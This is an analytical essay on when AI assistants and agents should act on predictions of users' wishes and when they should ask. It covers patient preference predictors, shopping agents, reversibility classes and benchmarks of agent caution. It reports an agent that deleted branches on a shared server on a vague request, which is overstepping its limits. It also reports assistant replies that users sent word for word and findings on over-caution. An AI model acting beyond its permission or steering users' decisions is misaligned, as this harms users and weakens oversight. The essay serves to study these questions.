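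Such tests have to use people who can still speak, because nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of someone in a coma. These people answer about imagined illnesses, and they may feel differently once they are ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A model that exactly reproduced what someone said two years ago could still be wrong about what they would want now. Relatives face the same problem, although a daughter who visits every week may notice that her father has changed his mind.

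*Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital has successfully put one of these predictors into practice. It attributes this to their design, because the models are built to capture a few general preferences for every medical setting and leave out timing, relationships and the details of the case. After a severe brain injury, for example, the family may have to make a series of decisions over several days while the prognosis keeps changing. A single estimate that the patient "would not want aggressive treatment" does little to help them decide whether to wait a few more days.

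### Objections to predicting for patients

Some critics argue that a predictor fails to respect the patient even if it is accurate. Substituted judgment is supposed to honour the patient's own reasons, and a recommendation to stop treatment because most retired teachers would want that isn't based on those reasons. The objection has some force against using such a model alone, but less against using it to inform a relative, who can ask whether this retired teacher was like the others. Relatives also fail to respect the patient's values when they misjudge what the patient would want.

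The personalized version answers this objection by using the patient's own words, but it raises another. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's messages contain evidence about treatment, people should read them directly, in context. If the messages contain none, the language model will still produce an answer that sounds like the patient, based at best on what similar people tend to want.

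If a model writes "I've had enough, let me go" in a patient's style, her son may give it far more weight than he would give a statistic, even though she never wrote it. That is a good argument against having a model speak as the patient. But software could search fifteen years of her emails, which her family could not read in one night, and show them the five passages that matter, each with its date and the messages around it. Without such evidence, an estimate based on similar people may still be better than a guess, provided it is clearly presented as an estimate.

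Predictors trained on medical records may also get patients' wishes wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have an order telling doctors not to attempt resuscitation. Cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine each explain part of this. A model trained on these records can't distinguish patients who wanted resuscitation from those who feared that doctors would neglect them if they declined it.

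Mistakenly starting treatment is also usually easier to correct than mistakenly withholding it. Doctors can often start a treatment, such as a ventilator, and withdraw it later if the patient doesn't improve or new evidence of their wishes turns up, but they can't reverse a death that results from withholding it. An uncertain prediction of what the patient would want therefore favors a limited period of treatment over none. However, the patient may suffer in the meantime, and some families find stopping a treatment harder than never starting it.

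People with dementia are a more difficult case than patients in a coma, because many can still show what they like, and it may not be what they once said they would like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting conflict between respecting the present self and respecting the earlier one, who may have left written instructions. If the illness has changed the person deeply enough, following those instructions is like binding them to a stranger's wishes. A predictor trained on emails from before the illness would predict the earlier self's wishes, so relying on it would give them priority without anyone having decided to do so. Carers don't need a predictor for small matters such as food, music or company, because they can offer something and see how the person responds.

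The case for prediction is weakest when the patient can still decide. Villiger cites another philosopher, Schwan, who suggests that a personalized predictor might help justify overruling competent patients whose decisions conflict with their deeper commitments. But the doctor would then be trusting a simulation of them over what they say themselves, even though they can explain the conflict or say they have changed their minds. The doctor could reasonably mention what the model predicted and ask them about it.

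### What assistants do with personal decisions

Most people who ask an AI about a life-changing decision are in this last position, since they can think, talk and wait. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when a user asks, for example, whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons rather than give a direct answer. The company said new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would follow soon.

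This policy suits choices in which present and future values conflict. The assistant should still give the odds, and take a position when the answer is clear. If someone's partner has started hitting them, the assistant should tell them that violence often gets worse and that they should get to safety, rather than give them a balanced list of pros and cons.

Helping someone think can also be more useful than giving them an answer. Villiger discusses choices between options that are valuable in different ways, with neither better overall, such as becoming a doctor or a philosopher. No prediction can identify the right option, but a conversation may help the person find a reason they want to commit to. Adopting the AI's verdict would not count as committing. An AI that infers preferences from behaviour may not notice such a choice, because someone who has committed to tennis over football acts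 just like someone who always preferred tennis.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, identifies a related difficulty for advisers that adapt to their users. An adviser that holds people to the values they started with may tie them to ideals they have outgrown, but one that follows every change in who they want to be may mistake a bad week for a change of character. Lang recommends that the adviser reason with the user about which has happened. If someone who has always wanted children says after a miserable family holiday that they don't, an assistant could remind them of what they used to say and ask what has changed.

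HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues published in 2025, uses simulated requests to test whether assistants support users' control over their own lives. One of its six parts, "Defer Important Decisions", tests whether an assistant leaves major choices to the user. Across all six parts, assistants showed low to moderate support, with large differences between developers, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Language models wrote the requests and graded the replies, so the scores don't measure what happens to people who ask such questions.

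*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for cases in which its help could distort users' beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. About one conversation in 6,000 had severe potential to lead users to act against their values. In some cases, Claude wrote complete messages about personal matters, which users seemed to send word for word.

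The study measured the potential for harm, and the researchers usually couldn't tell what users went on to do or whether they regretted it. The low rate of one in 6,000 is an average that includes many conversations about code and spreadsheets. Severe problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users also tended to rate conversations higher when they had more potential for harm, so a developer who relied on those ratings would risk training an assistant to make people's decisions for them.

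## Songs, books and groceries

Most songs, books and groceries take little money or time to try and are easy to give up. A reader who picks a dull novel loses a few euros and an evening, and can stop at page 30. As with the song in the earlier example, an assistant that hides such a book prevents very little harm, and wrongly hiding a few books the reader would have liked can easily outweigh that benefit.

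### Putting the trials in order

Prediction is still useful here because nobody has time to try everything. The song predictor in that example ruled out 30% of the songs the listener would have liked and 80% of the others. One song in five suited the listener. Suppose they have time for 50 new songs this month. They will like about 10 if they pick at random, and about 23 if they pick only from songs the predictor expects them to like.

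When the assistant skips a song, it now plays a more promising one instead. The predictor is no better than before, but the replacement makes up for most of what the listener loses when the assistant skips songs they would have liked.

The listener still never hears six of every 20 songs they would have liked, and those six may all belong to one style. The assistant could fill ten of the 50 places with songs drawn at random from the ones it would normally skip. The listener will like only about one of the ten, so the number of songs they like that month will fall from 23 to between 19 and 20. In exchange, the assistant finds out how often its warnings are wrong, and the listener may discover a style they would otherwise have missed.

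Sunstein worried that personalized defaults based on past choices would keep giving people more of the same. Doerfler, in *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book *Choosing Not to Choose*, replies that a film service could build in a "diversity quotient", such as making 2% of its selections contemporary Scandinavian films. Doerfler also doubts that people explore much when left to themselves. Someone facing thousands of films at the end of a long day may well settle for another James Bond. In that case, an assistant that sometimes picked unfamiliar films would teach them more than choosing for themselves would.

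### How a strike changed commuters' routes

London commuters had explored too little, even though trying another route would have taken only a few extra minutes. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who took the Underground every working morning. Some could travel as usual, while others had to find a different route for two days. Every station was open again on 7 February, so anyone who preferred their old route could go back to it.

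The researchers looked at 6,946 commuters who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. They compared those who had left their usual route during the strike with those who had not. On 14 February, a week after the stations reopened, the share making a different journey from before the strike was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their usual route. The records end there, so they don't show how many people switched permanently.

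Other ways of deciding whom the strike had affected gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points. Larcom and colleagues think these are too low, partly because the records don't show where people change trains, so some affected commuters were counted in the comparison group. The University of Cambridge also puts the share who kept their new route at about one in 20. But the higher figure may include some people who were about to change route anyway, for example because of a new job.

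Many commuters seem to have missed better routes because they lacked information. The Underground map distorts distances so much that people pay to ride between Covent Garden and Leicester Square, which are 260 metres apart. Affected commuters were generally more likely to change their journey in areas where the map was more distorted. People on slow lines also seemed more likely to switch, though the evidence for this was weaker. Online journey planners already existed and could have corrected some of these mistakes. Planners are less useful for predicting how crowded a train will be or whether the walk from the station is pleasant.

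Compared with other commuters, those affected by the strike afterwards spent an average of about 20 seconds less on public transport per trip, even counting the many who went back to their old route. At two trips a day, that adds up to about ten hours over four years. The strike added about 4.5 minutes to each of four trips, or 18 minutes per affected commuter, so on average they made up the lost time within 27 working days. However, the records cover only the time between checking in and checking out, so someone who gets off two stops early and walks will appear to save time even if they reach work later.

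Larcom and colleagues value the saving at about £380 per person. Never trying the most promising alternative would make sense only if a commuter found one day's experiment more unpleasant than losing £380, which the researchers consider implausible. Their figure relies on a study of life satisfaction that implies a value of nearly £50 for each hour of commuting avoided. At £14 an hour, roughly an average Londoner's take-home pay at the time, ten hours would be worth £140, which is still a lot to give up to avoid trying another route once. In the abstract of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version, Larcom and colleagues say, slightly more cautiously, that the cost of searching cannot explain the missed routes on its own.

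The stakes of a habit therefore depend on how often it recurs. A bad song is over in three minutes, but a slow route or an uncomfortable pillow does a little harm every day. Trying an alternative is inconvenient only once, and if it turns out to be better, the person benefits every time afterwards. A one-in-twenty chance of saving two minutes a day for 900 days is worth 90 minutes on average, which justifies a detour that takes an extra ten. An assistant that knows someone's routine could suggest a detour like this every few months, on a day when they are not in a hurry. Most of these detours will be no better than the usual route, so weekly suggestions would soon become annoying.

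### Chores

People who explore jazz usually enjoy the search as well as the records they find, but few people enjoy searching for soap. Most brands work well enough, and learning that one smells of lemon doesn't help with later choices. Since *G* and *S* are both close to zero, the main drawback of letting the person choose is the time it takes. An assistant can save that time by reordering whatever the person bought last. It should check the price occasionally, because paying €2 too much every week comes to €104 a year.

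Shopping that one person finds a chore may be enjoyable or important to another. A keen cook may want to pick the tomatoes, and someone with eczema has good reason to choose soap carefully. The assistant can ask once which kinds of shopping the person would like to stop thinking about.

Sunstein surveyed people about both kinds of purchase. One question described a bookseller that uses what it knows about customers to send them books and charge their cards. Of those surveyed, 41% would enrol, but 71% disapproved of automatic enrolment. If the same people answered both questions, at least 12% would enrol but objected to automatic enrolment. These people are willing to rely on the seller's predictions but want to make that decision themselves.

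Another question described a monitoring system that buys household goods when they run out. Doerfler reports that Harvard undergraduates overwhelmingly said they would want it. People recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and a nationally representative sample were far less keen. Few of those who rejected the system can have done so because they enjoy choosing goods such as toilet paper. Sunstein suggests that students may be more comfortable with such technology because they are young, or may especially dislike shopping for household goods.

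Doerfler thinks a more likely explanation is that Harvard students are richer and have less to fear from automatic charges. Doerfler cites a Federal Reserve study in which 47% of Americans could not cover a $400 emergency or would have to borrow or sell something to do so. Someone in that position may not care which soap arrives but may care a lot whether $20 leaves their account before or after payday. The assistant can choose the soap itself but ask before it pays.

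Sunstein's surveys are more than ten years old, and people have since become used to shopping with AI. *Shopping Reasoning Bench* (Fan, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversational shopping assistants now serve hundreds of millions of customers. But popular products such as Amazon's Rufus and ChatGPT's shopping research recommend items for the customer to pick from, so their popularity doesn't show that people now accept purchases they haven't approved.

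### When to guess and when to ask

An assistant that knows only part of what someone wants can guess the rest or ask. Asking about everything is tiresome. Tran, Li and colleagues note in *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* that vague requests already lead to too much back-and-forth on shopping sites. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) work out how many questions are worthwhile.

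In the model, each person belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes and has a fixed chance of disagreeing with their group on any one item. The assistant knows how common each group is but not which one the person belongs to. It asks about some items and guesses the others. Each question is as bad for the person as one wrong guess.

Suppose a grocery order has ten items, each available in a cheap and an expensive version. Thrifty shoppers mostly want the cheap ones, and other shoppers mostly want the expensive ones. The table shows the average number of items the assistant gets right, minus the number of questions it asks, for three invented cases.

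| Share of thrifty shoppers | How often people follow their group's taste | No questions | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 5.0 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 60% | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

In the first case, one question is worth asking because the answer helps a good deal in predicting the other nine items. In the second, people differ from their group so often that one answer is of little help in predicting the rest.

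The third case is more troubling because the assistant gets the best average score by asking nothing and treating everyone as a big spender. Most shoppers then get nine items out of ten as they wanted, but thrifty shoppers get only one. Thrifty shoppers have little effect on the average because they make up only a tenth of the total, but they are the most likely to be short of money if the assistant buys the expensive version of everything.

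Park and colleagues therefore also calculate what the assistant should do if it gives extra weight to the people it serves worst. They tested this on the preferences of 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as the ones they liked. They treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the best average result, while the benefit of asking only one or two did not outweigh the burden of asking. As the people who fared worst were given more weight, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

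In the theoretical model, where each question is more of a burden, giving these people extra weight raises the best number of questions only up to a point. If the weight is extreme, the assistant does best to ask nothing, because questions burden everyone and cannot rule out a very bad set of guesses for an unusual person.

The sushi test treats all wrong guesses as equally bad. An assistant that guessed a person liked none of the ten would always be right about eight and miss both favourites. For food that people enjoy exploring, missing a favourite should count for much more than serving one disappointing piece.

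### When the shopper doesn't know either

Park and colleagues also assume that people can answer the questions, but many participants in the sweater study could not. The simulated shoppers in CoShop, a benchmark for language models that Saracay and colleagues published in June 2026, have the same difficulty. CoShop has 300 shoppers, divided equally between clothes, films and books. Each is based on a real person's history and is looking for the last item that person bought or rated highly.

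A shopper starts with a few easy preferences, such as price or genre, which are not quite enough to identify the item. They form others only if the agent asks about, shows or explains the right things, and they pick from the agent's final five items using only the preferences they have formed by then.

The five models tested each helped shoppers form at most 54% of their preferences, even in the category where the model did best. The models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features, so shoppers never formed the preferences that depended on those explanations. GPT-5.2 found the right item 57% of the time when questions alone could settle every preference, but only 27.7% of the time when some preferences needed examples or explanations. It ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm something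 shoppers had already said.

GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, usually used all five turns and had the highest average success rate, at 36%. Its longer conversations apparently made up for its weak searching. Given a complete list of preferences for a film or book, it found the right one only 17% of the time, often because it kept searching without ever giving an answer.

Saracay and colleagues showed two models a shopper's past purchases or ratings, and both did worse. GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate fell to 24%, and that of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, fell from 19% to 13%. This result counts against the idea that a bookseller can work out what customers want from their order history, although systems built for that purpose may do better than these general models. Fuller descriptions helped much more, raising GPT-4.1 mini's success rate to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions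 of its examples with complete ones.

The results also support leaving the final choice to the shopper. Simulated shoppers who had full descriptions of the five items and knew all their own preferences picked the right item more often than any agent ranked it first, so an agent that bought its own top choice would have done worse.

CoShop counts only the item the real person bought as correct, so an agent gets no credit for leading a shopper to a sweater they would like more. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents help people reach a choice they would have made anyway, but it doesn't test whether agents can help people find something they would never have looked for. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

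### Sending things back

Shoppers can often find out whether a physical product suits them by trying it at home. European Union law makes many online purchases reversible, which allows for such trials. The Consumer Rights Directive, in the version published on EUR-Lex (2022), gives consumers 14 days after delivery to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery.

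The buyer usually pays to send the goods back. They must also pay for any loss in value caused by handling the goods more than needed to check what they are like and whether they work. A buyer can put on a sweater to find out whether it itches, but wearing it to the office for a week could reduce the refund. If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about the right to withdraw, the buyer has up to 12 months longer to use it.

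The directive's right of withdrawal applies to books, but many songs and groceries are exempt. Buyers lose the right when they unseal a CD, or when a download begins if they agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that they would lose the right. Fresh food is exempt because it spoils, and some sealed products become exempt for hygiene reasons once opened. The right also does not apply to goods made to the buyer's specifications, single issues of magazines, or hotel rooms and leisure activities booked for a particular date.

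These exceptions matter more for a made-to-measure suit or a weekend in a hotel than for a one-euro yoghurt, which is cheap to try even without a refund. Before buying anything expensive, an assistant should check whether an exception applies. If one does, the assistant needs a better prediction or the person's explicit approval.

Even where the right to withdraw applies, it has often been hard to use. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* describes consumers having to search for forms, write emails or find their way through customer support. A new Article 11a requires online sellers to provide a withdrawal function from 19 June 2026, subject to each country writing the rule into its own law (Van Bael & Bellis, *The online withdrawal button*, 2026). The aim is to make withdrawing as easy as buying. According to Heywood's *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts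 from June 19 2026*, the customer withdraws in one step and confirms in a second. In Germany, the requirement covers goods, services, digital content and financial services, and Freshfields (2026) notes that it also applies to foreign sellers whose online consumer contracts fall under German law.

Easy returns change what an assistant should order. Suppose a sweater has a 50% chance of suiting someone. If it does, they gain €30 in value beyond the price. If it doesn't and they can't return it, they lose €40, so ordering it loses €5 on average. If they can send it back for €4, ordering it gains €13 on average. Ordering three such sweaters, each with an independent 50% chance, and keeping at most one gains €17.75 on average, because at least one will suit them seven times out of eight. Predicting which sweater will suit them therefore matters less than it would if every sale were final.

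### Whether people like what they can return

The option to return something may make people like it less. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to print photographs, then asked each to keep one of two prints and give up the other. Some had to make a final choice, while others could swap the prints over the next few days. During those days, students who could not swap developed a stronger preference for the print they had kept than students who could, although only one student wanted to swap. A similar difference remained after the chance to swap ended, though it was only marginally significant.

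Other students had to predict how much they would like their prints. They didn't expect the option of swapping to make any difference.

Students who knew their choice was final may have chosen more carefully. A second experiment avoided this problem by waiting until people had chosen before telling them whether they could swap. Participants ranked nine art posters, then picked either their third or fourth favourite to take home. Fifteen minutes later, people who had to keep their poster ranked it about 0.7 places higher on average, while those who could swap it ranked it about the same as before. In a third experiment, most people said they would prefer to have the option to swap.

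Gilbert and Ebert explain that people look for the good side of something they can't change, but stay alert to the faults of something they could still return. But their evidence is thin. The main comparisons involved only 25 and 29 people, and both results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. No larger direct replication seems to have been published, though the poster experiment would be easy to repeat.

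Even if the effect is real, it doesn't weaken the case for returning things that have to fit or work. The students had already seen both prints or both posters, so they had little new to learn while they could still swap. Someone who has just received a pair of shoes doesn't yet know whether they pinch, and looking for the good side won't make them fit. An assistant should therefore ask about the shoes a few days before the return period ends. It doesn't need to keep reminding someone that they can still return a poster, unless they say they dislike it.

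## Software agents that act on a user's behalf

A software agent can make recommendations, but it can also place an order, send an email or delete a file. When it acts without asking, it relies on a prediction of what the user wants. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused parallel versions of a program. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

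Researchers and developers have written rules for software agents based on what is at stake and whether an action can be undone. Most of these rules specify when an agent should ask for permission. They rarely account for whether the user would benefit from trying something themselves.

The inequality used for drugs and songs can also show when an agent should ask its user, with the user's answer replacing the test. Suppose an agent correctly predicts what its user wants 95% of the time, and answering a question takes the user half a minute. A document in the wrong folder takes two minutes to fix, so acting without asking loses 0.1 minutes on average. That is less than the question would take, so the agent should go ahead. If an email to the wrong client does as much harm as five wasted hours, acting without asking loses the equivalent of 15 minutes on average, and the agent should ask, provided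 the user reads the question.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what it takes to reverse them. It comes with draft ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, such as commands for reading a file or changing a database.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent has changed | Looking something up in a database | Act |
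| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier version | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
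| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Sending a report to someone outside the company | Never act alone |

The agent may take an R4 action only with the user's approval. Any tool the system doesn't recognise counts as R4 unless a trusted description supports a lower class. An online order that the buyer can return for €4 would fit R2.

The classes don't account for the size of the harm. A one-word thank-you to a client is as irreversible as sending that client another customer's bank details, and an agent that relied only on the classes would ask the user about both. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want developers to consider severity as well as the classes.

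An agent can completely undo a change only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to restore it, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

Restoring a backup can also do damage if someone else has since edited the file. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a colleague who edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but erased the colleague's work in every test. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and kept the colleague's changes if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's. If both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

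Programmers use Git to record versions of their code. One common Git command for undoing a saved version, or *commit*, removes whichever commit is newest. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place.

A backup can't undo a message that people have already read. Deleting a public post removes the text, but readers still know what it said, and some may have acted on it.

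Even closing a browser tab is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box, but Safari left the box empty. None of the three restored an unsaved draft in an editor with formatting. A label based only on the tool's name will therefore sometimes be wrong.

The draft ratings are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 changed to a more serious class.

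Waghmare and Sufi's system also did not reduce the number of questions. When they replayed records of 1,209 ordinary tasks carried out by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system would have interrupted 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. It did better against attacks, stopping the harmful action in all 29 cases they could trace, while the simple rule stopped 18. The improvement came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak of private data.

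### How models respond to stakes and reversibility

AI models already become more cautious when they can't undo an action, some much more than others. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse. Many tests count asking for permission and requesting information as one response, but an agent needs them for different reasons. If a folder holds two files called final_report.pdf, the agent has to know which one the user means. An agent about to delete a file permanently may need consent even when it knows exactly what to do.

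Most scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in only one feature. Twelve pairs varied the stakes and twelve varied reversibility. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, which keeps it for 30 days, in one version and deleting it permanently in the other. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in how often six of the models chose to act.

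| Model | When stakes rose | When the action became irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15.0 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 20.0 |

These figures are rough because a later check found that 13 of the 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. On the stakes pairs without this flaw, the fall shrank to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and grew to 100 for Opus 4.8.

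It is also unclear how a careful person would have answered. Three computer science students labelled all 156 scenarios. All three agreed on 79, and each gave a different answer on seven. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.54 on whether the agent should act and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right.

The students' majority answers changed by 10 points for stakes and 10 for reversibility, much less than the models' did. Each figure is a net change of one pair out of ten usable pairs. The students already wanted the agent to hold back in nine of the ten low-stakes versions, so the small change for stakes doesn't show that people care little about them.

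Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model, although raising the stakes never changed its behaviour. Pochampally also wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words and for phrases about missing information. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models, but its answer changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. A model can therefore score well by being about as cautious as people are on average, even if it is cautious in the wrong cases.

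Every model also stopped to ask less often when given 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools, than when judging a proposed action. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 19.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause of the drop is unknown, because the models had to devise the action themselves and the instructions didn't mention permission.

Explicit rules worked much better. Three of the models made the right decision at least 97% of the time when a written policy settled whether to act or ask. A user who wants an agent to ask before permanently deleting anything should probably tell it to.

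### An email to a professor

Factors other than the stakes also affect what people want from an agent. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) reports on 20 computer science undergraduates who each gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

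The researchers classed writing and sending an email to a professor as a task with moderate stakes. Trust averaged 3.10 and the wish for approval 4.65. In the task with the highest stakes, the agent had to identify the final version of an assignment and check that nothing was missing before submission. Trust was higher there, at 3.80, and the wish for approval was only 2.40, about the same as for planning a schedule.

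High stakes alone apparently did not make the students want control. But the email was both irreversible and visible to someone else, so the study can't show which of the two mattered. The researchers' task list classes the assignment check as irreversible, although the agent only named a file, which the student could look at before handing it in. The students also thought the agent did worst on the email, which may explain some of the lost trust.

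DelegationBench offers weak evidence that visibility matters less than reversibility. At least two of its three annotators approved every action in the visibility comparison, whether or not other people would see the result. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary visibility and reversibility separately with real users.

All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for cases where a user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked permission before acting. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still wanted to see it first, in case they wanted to add or remove something.

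### Irreversible actions in practice

Agents seem to take irreversible actions rarely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, which are single steps such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. It judged that 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% involved a person in some way. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

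By contrast, 21% of the tools on Waghmare and Sufi's list are irreversible. This differs from the share of tool calls that are irreversible, since an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times before it sends one email. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where edits are usually easy to reverse. The share of irreversible calls may rise as agents take on more work in sales, finance and customer service.

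Irreversible steps can add up over a long task, even though they are only 0.8% of steps. If they occurred at random, a 100-step task would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks will have none and some will have several.

In their published rules, developers mostly tell agents to use judgment. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes agents that fill in details the user left out while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In the rules themselves, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants and ask questions where appropriate.

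In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith treat excessive caution as a risk as real as harm. They generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, but think rules make most sense in cases such as when mistakes would be so serious that people need to be able to predict what the model will do.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a firmer safeguard. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an automatic check that aims to block any command that is irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. When a command is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking for manual approval. According to Anthropic, the check would block the deletion of the shared branches because the request was vague and nobody could undo the result.

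### When people stop reading the questions

Claude Code previously asked its users to approve each action by default, and they approved 97% of these requests. A high approval rate is expected, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and then surveyed 115. Among those who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

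An experiment by Anthropic suggests that people notice less than they think when reviewing permission requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

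The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have caught them all. A fair comparison must include how often the automatic check blocks safe commands, which corresponds to the false exclusions, *f*, in the decision rule.

Even so, the results weaken the case for asking. In the earlier example, a question about the email to a client prevented an average loss of 15 minutes, assuming the user would always notice the wrong address. If users noticed only 13.6% of such mistakes, the question would prevent a loss of about two minutes. At 5%, it would prevent a loss of 45 seconds, and answering it takes 30 seconds. Unnecessary questions therefore make the necessary ones less useful, because they use up attention that the user will need later.

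Fatigue also makes approvals a poor guide to what people want. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the person may just have been tired or had a deadline. An agent that learned from those approvals would predict that its user was happy with almost everything.

Letting people write their own rules in advance has not clearly solved the problem of overreach. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. People set most actions to "ask", so they still had to decide later, and they approved most of the overreach themselves.

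A better remedy is to make more actions reversible, so that the agent needs to ask permission less often. It can save a copy before it edits a file, or hold an email for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that permission requests should show whether and how the user can undo the action. People could then focus on the few requests where a mistake would be permanent.

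### Where learning drops out

All these rules compare the harm of an unwanted action with the nuisance of a question. They leave out *S*, the learning the user loses, so they would suit a user who had nothing left to learn.

Suppose an agent reads 400 advertisements for flats and shows its user five. Because the agent has only looked at web pages, this counts as R0 and needs no permission. But the agent has also ruled out 395 flats. If it wrongly assumes that the user would hate living on the ground floor, they may never find out that they would enjoy having a garden. R0 has the loosest policy, but it includes the mistaken exclusions that are hardest to notice.

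The classes also cover only what an agent does, but an agent can irreversibly turn down an option by doing nothing. If it waits for approval while the last concert tickets sell out, the user misses the concert, and there is no action to classify.

People can also lose skills without noticing. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and others in which students who used coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. Even if a student undoes all of the agent's edits, they may still have missed the practice.

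Some of the ways agents ask for input already help people learn what they want. The student who wanted to see the email before it went out might have found out what they wanted to say only by reading the draft. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stops work on its own, the most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases, compared with 11% for seeking approval). Comparing two drafts can help someone form a preference they couldn't have stated beforehand, just as examples helped people choose a sweater.

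Current rules treat reversibility as a reason for the agent to decide alone. It is equally a reason to let the user experiment, because a bad result does them little harm. The better choice depends on whether the user already knows what they like and how often the choice will come up again. Someone who will read a sales report every Monday for years, and has never thought about its layout, could try a different layout in each of the first three weeks and then pick a favourite. If the same person asks the agent to rename 200 photographs by date, it should save the old names and rename the files without asking which format they prefer.
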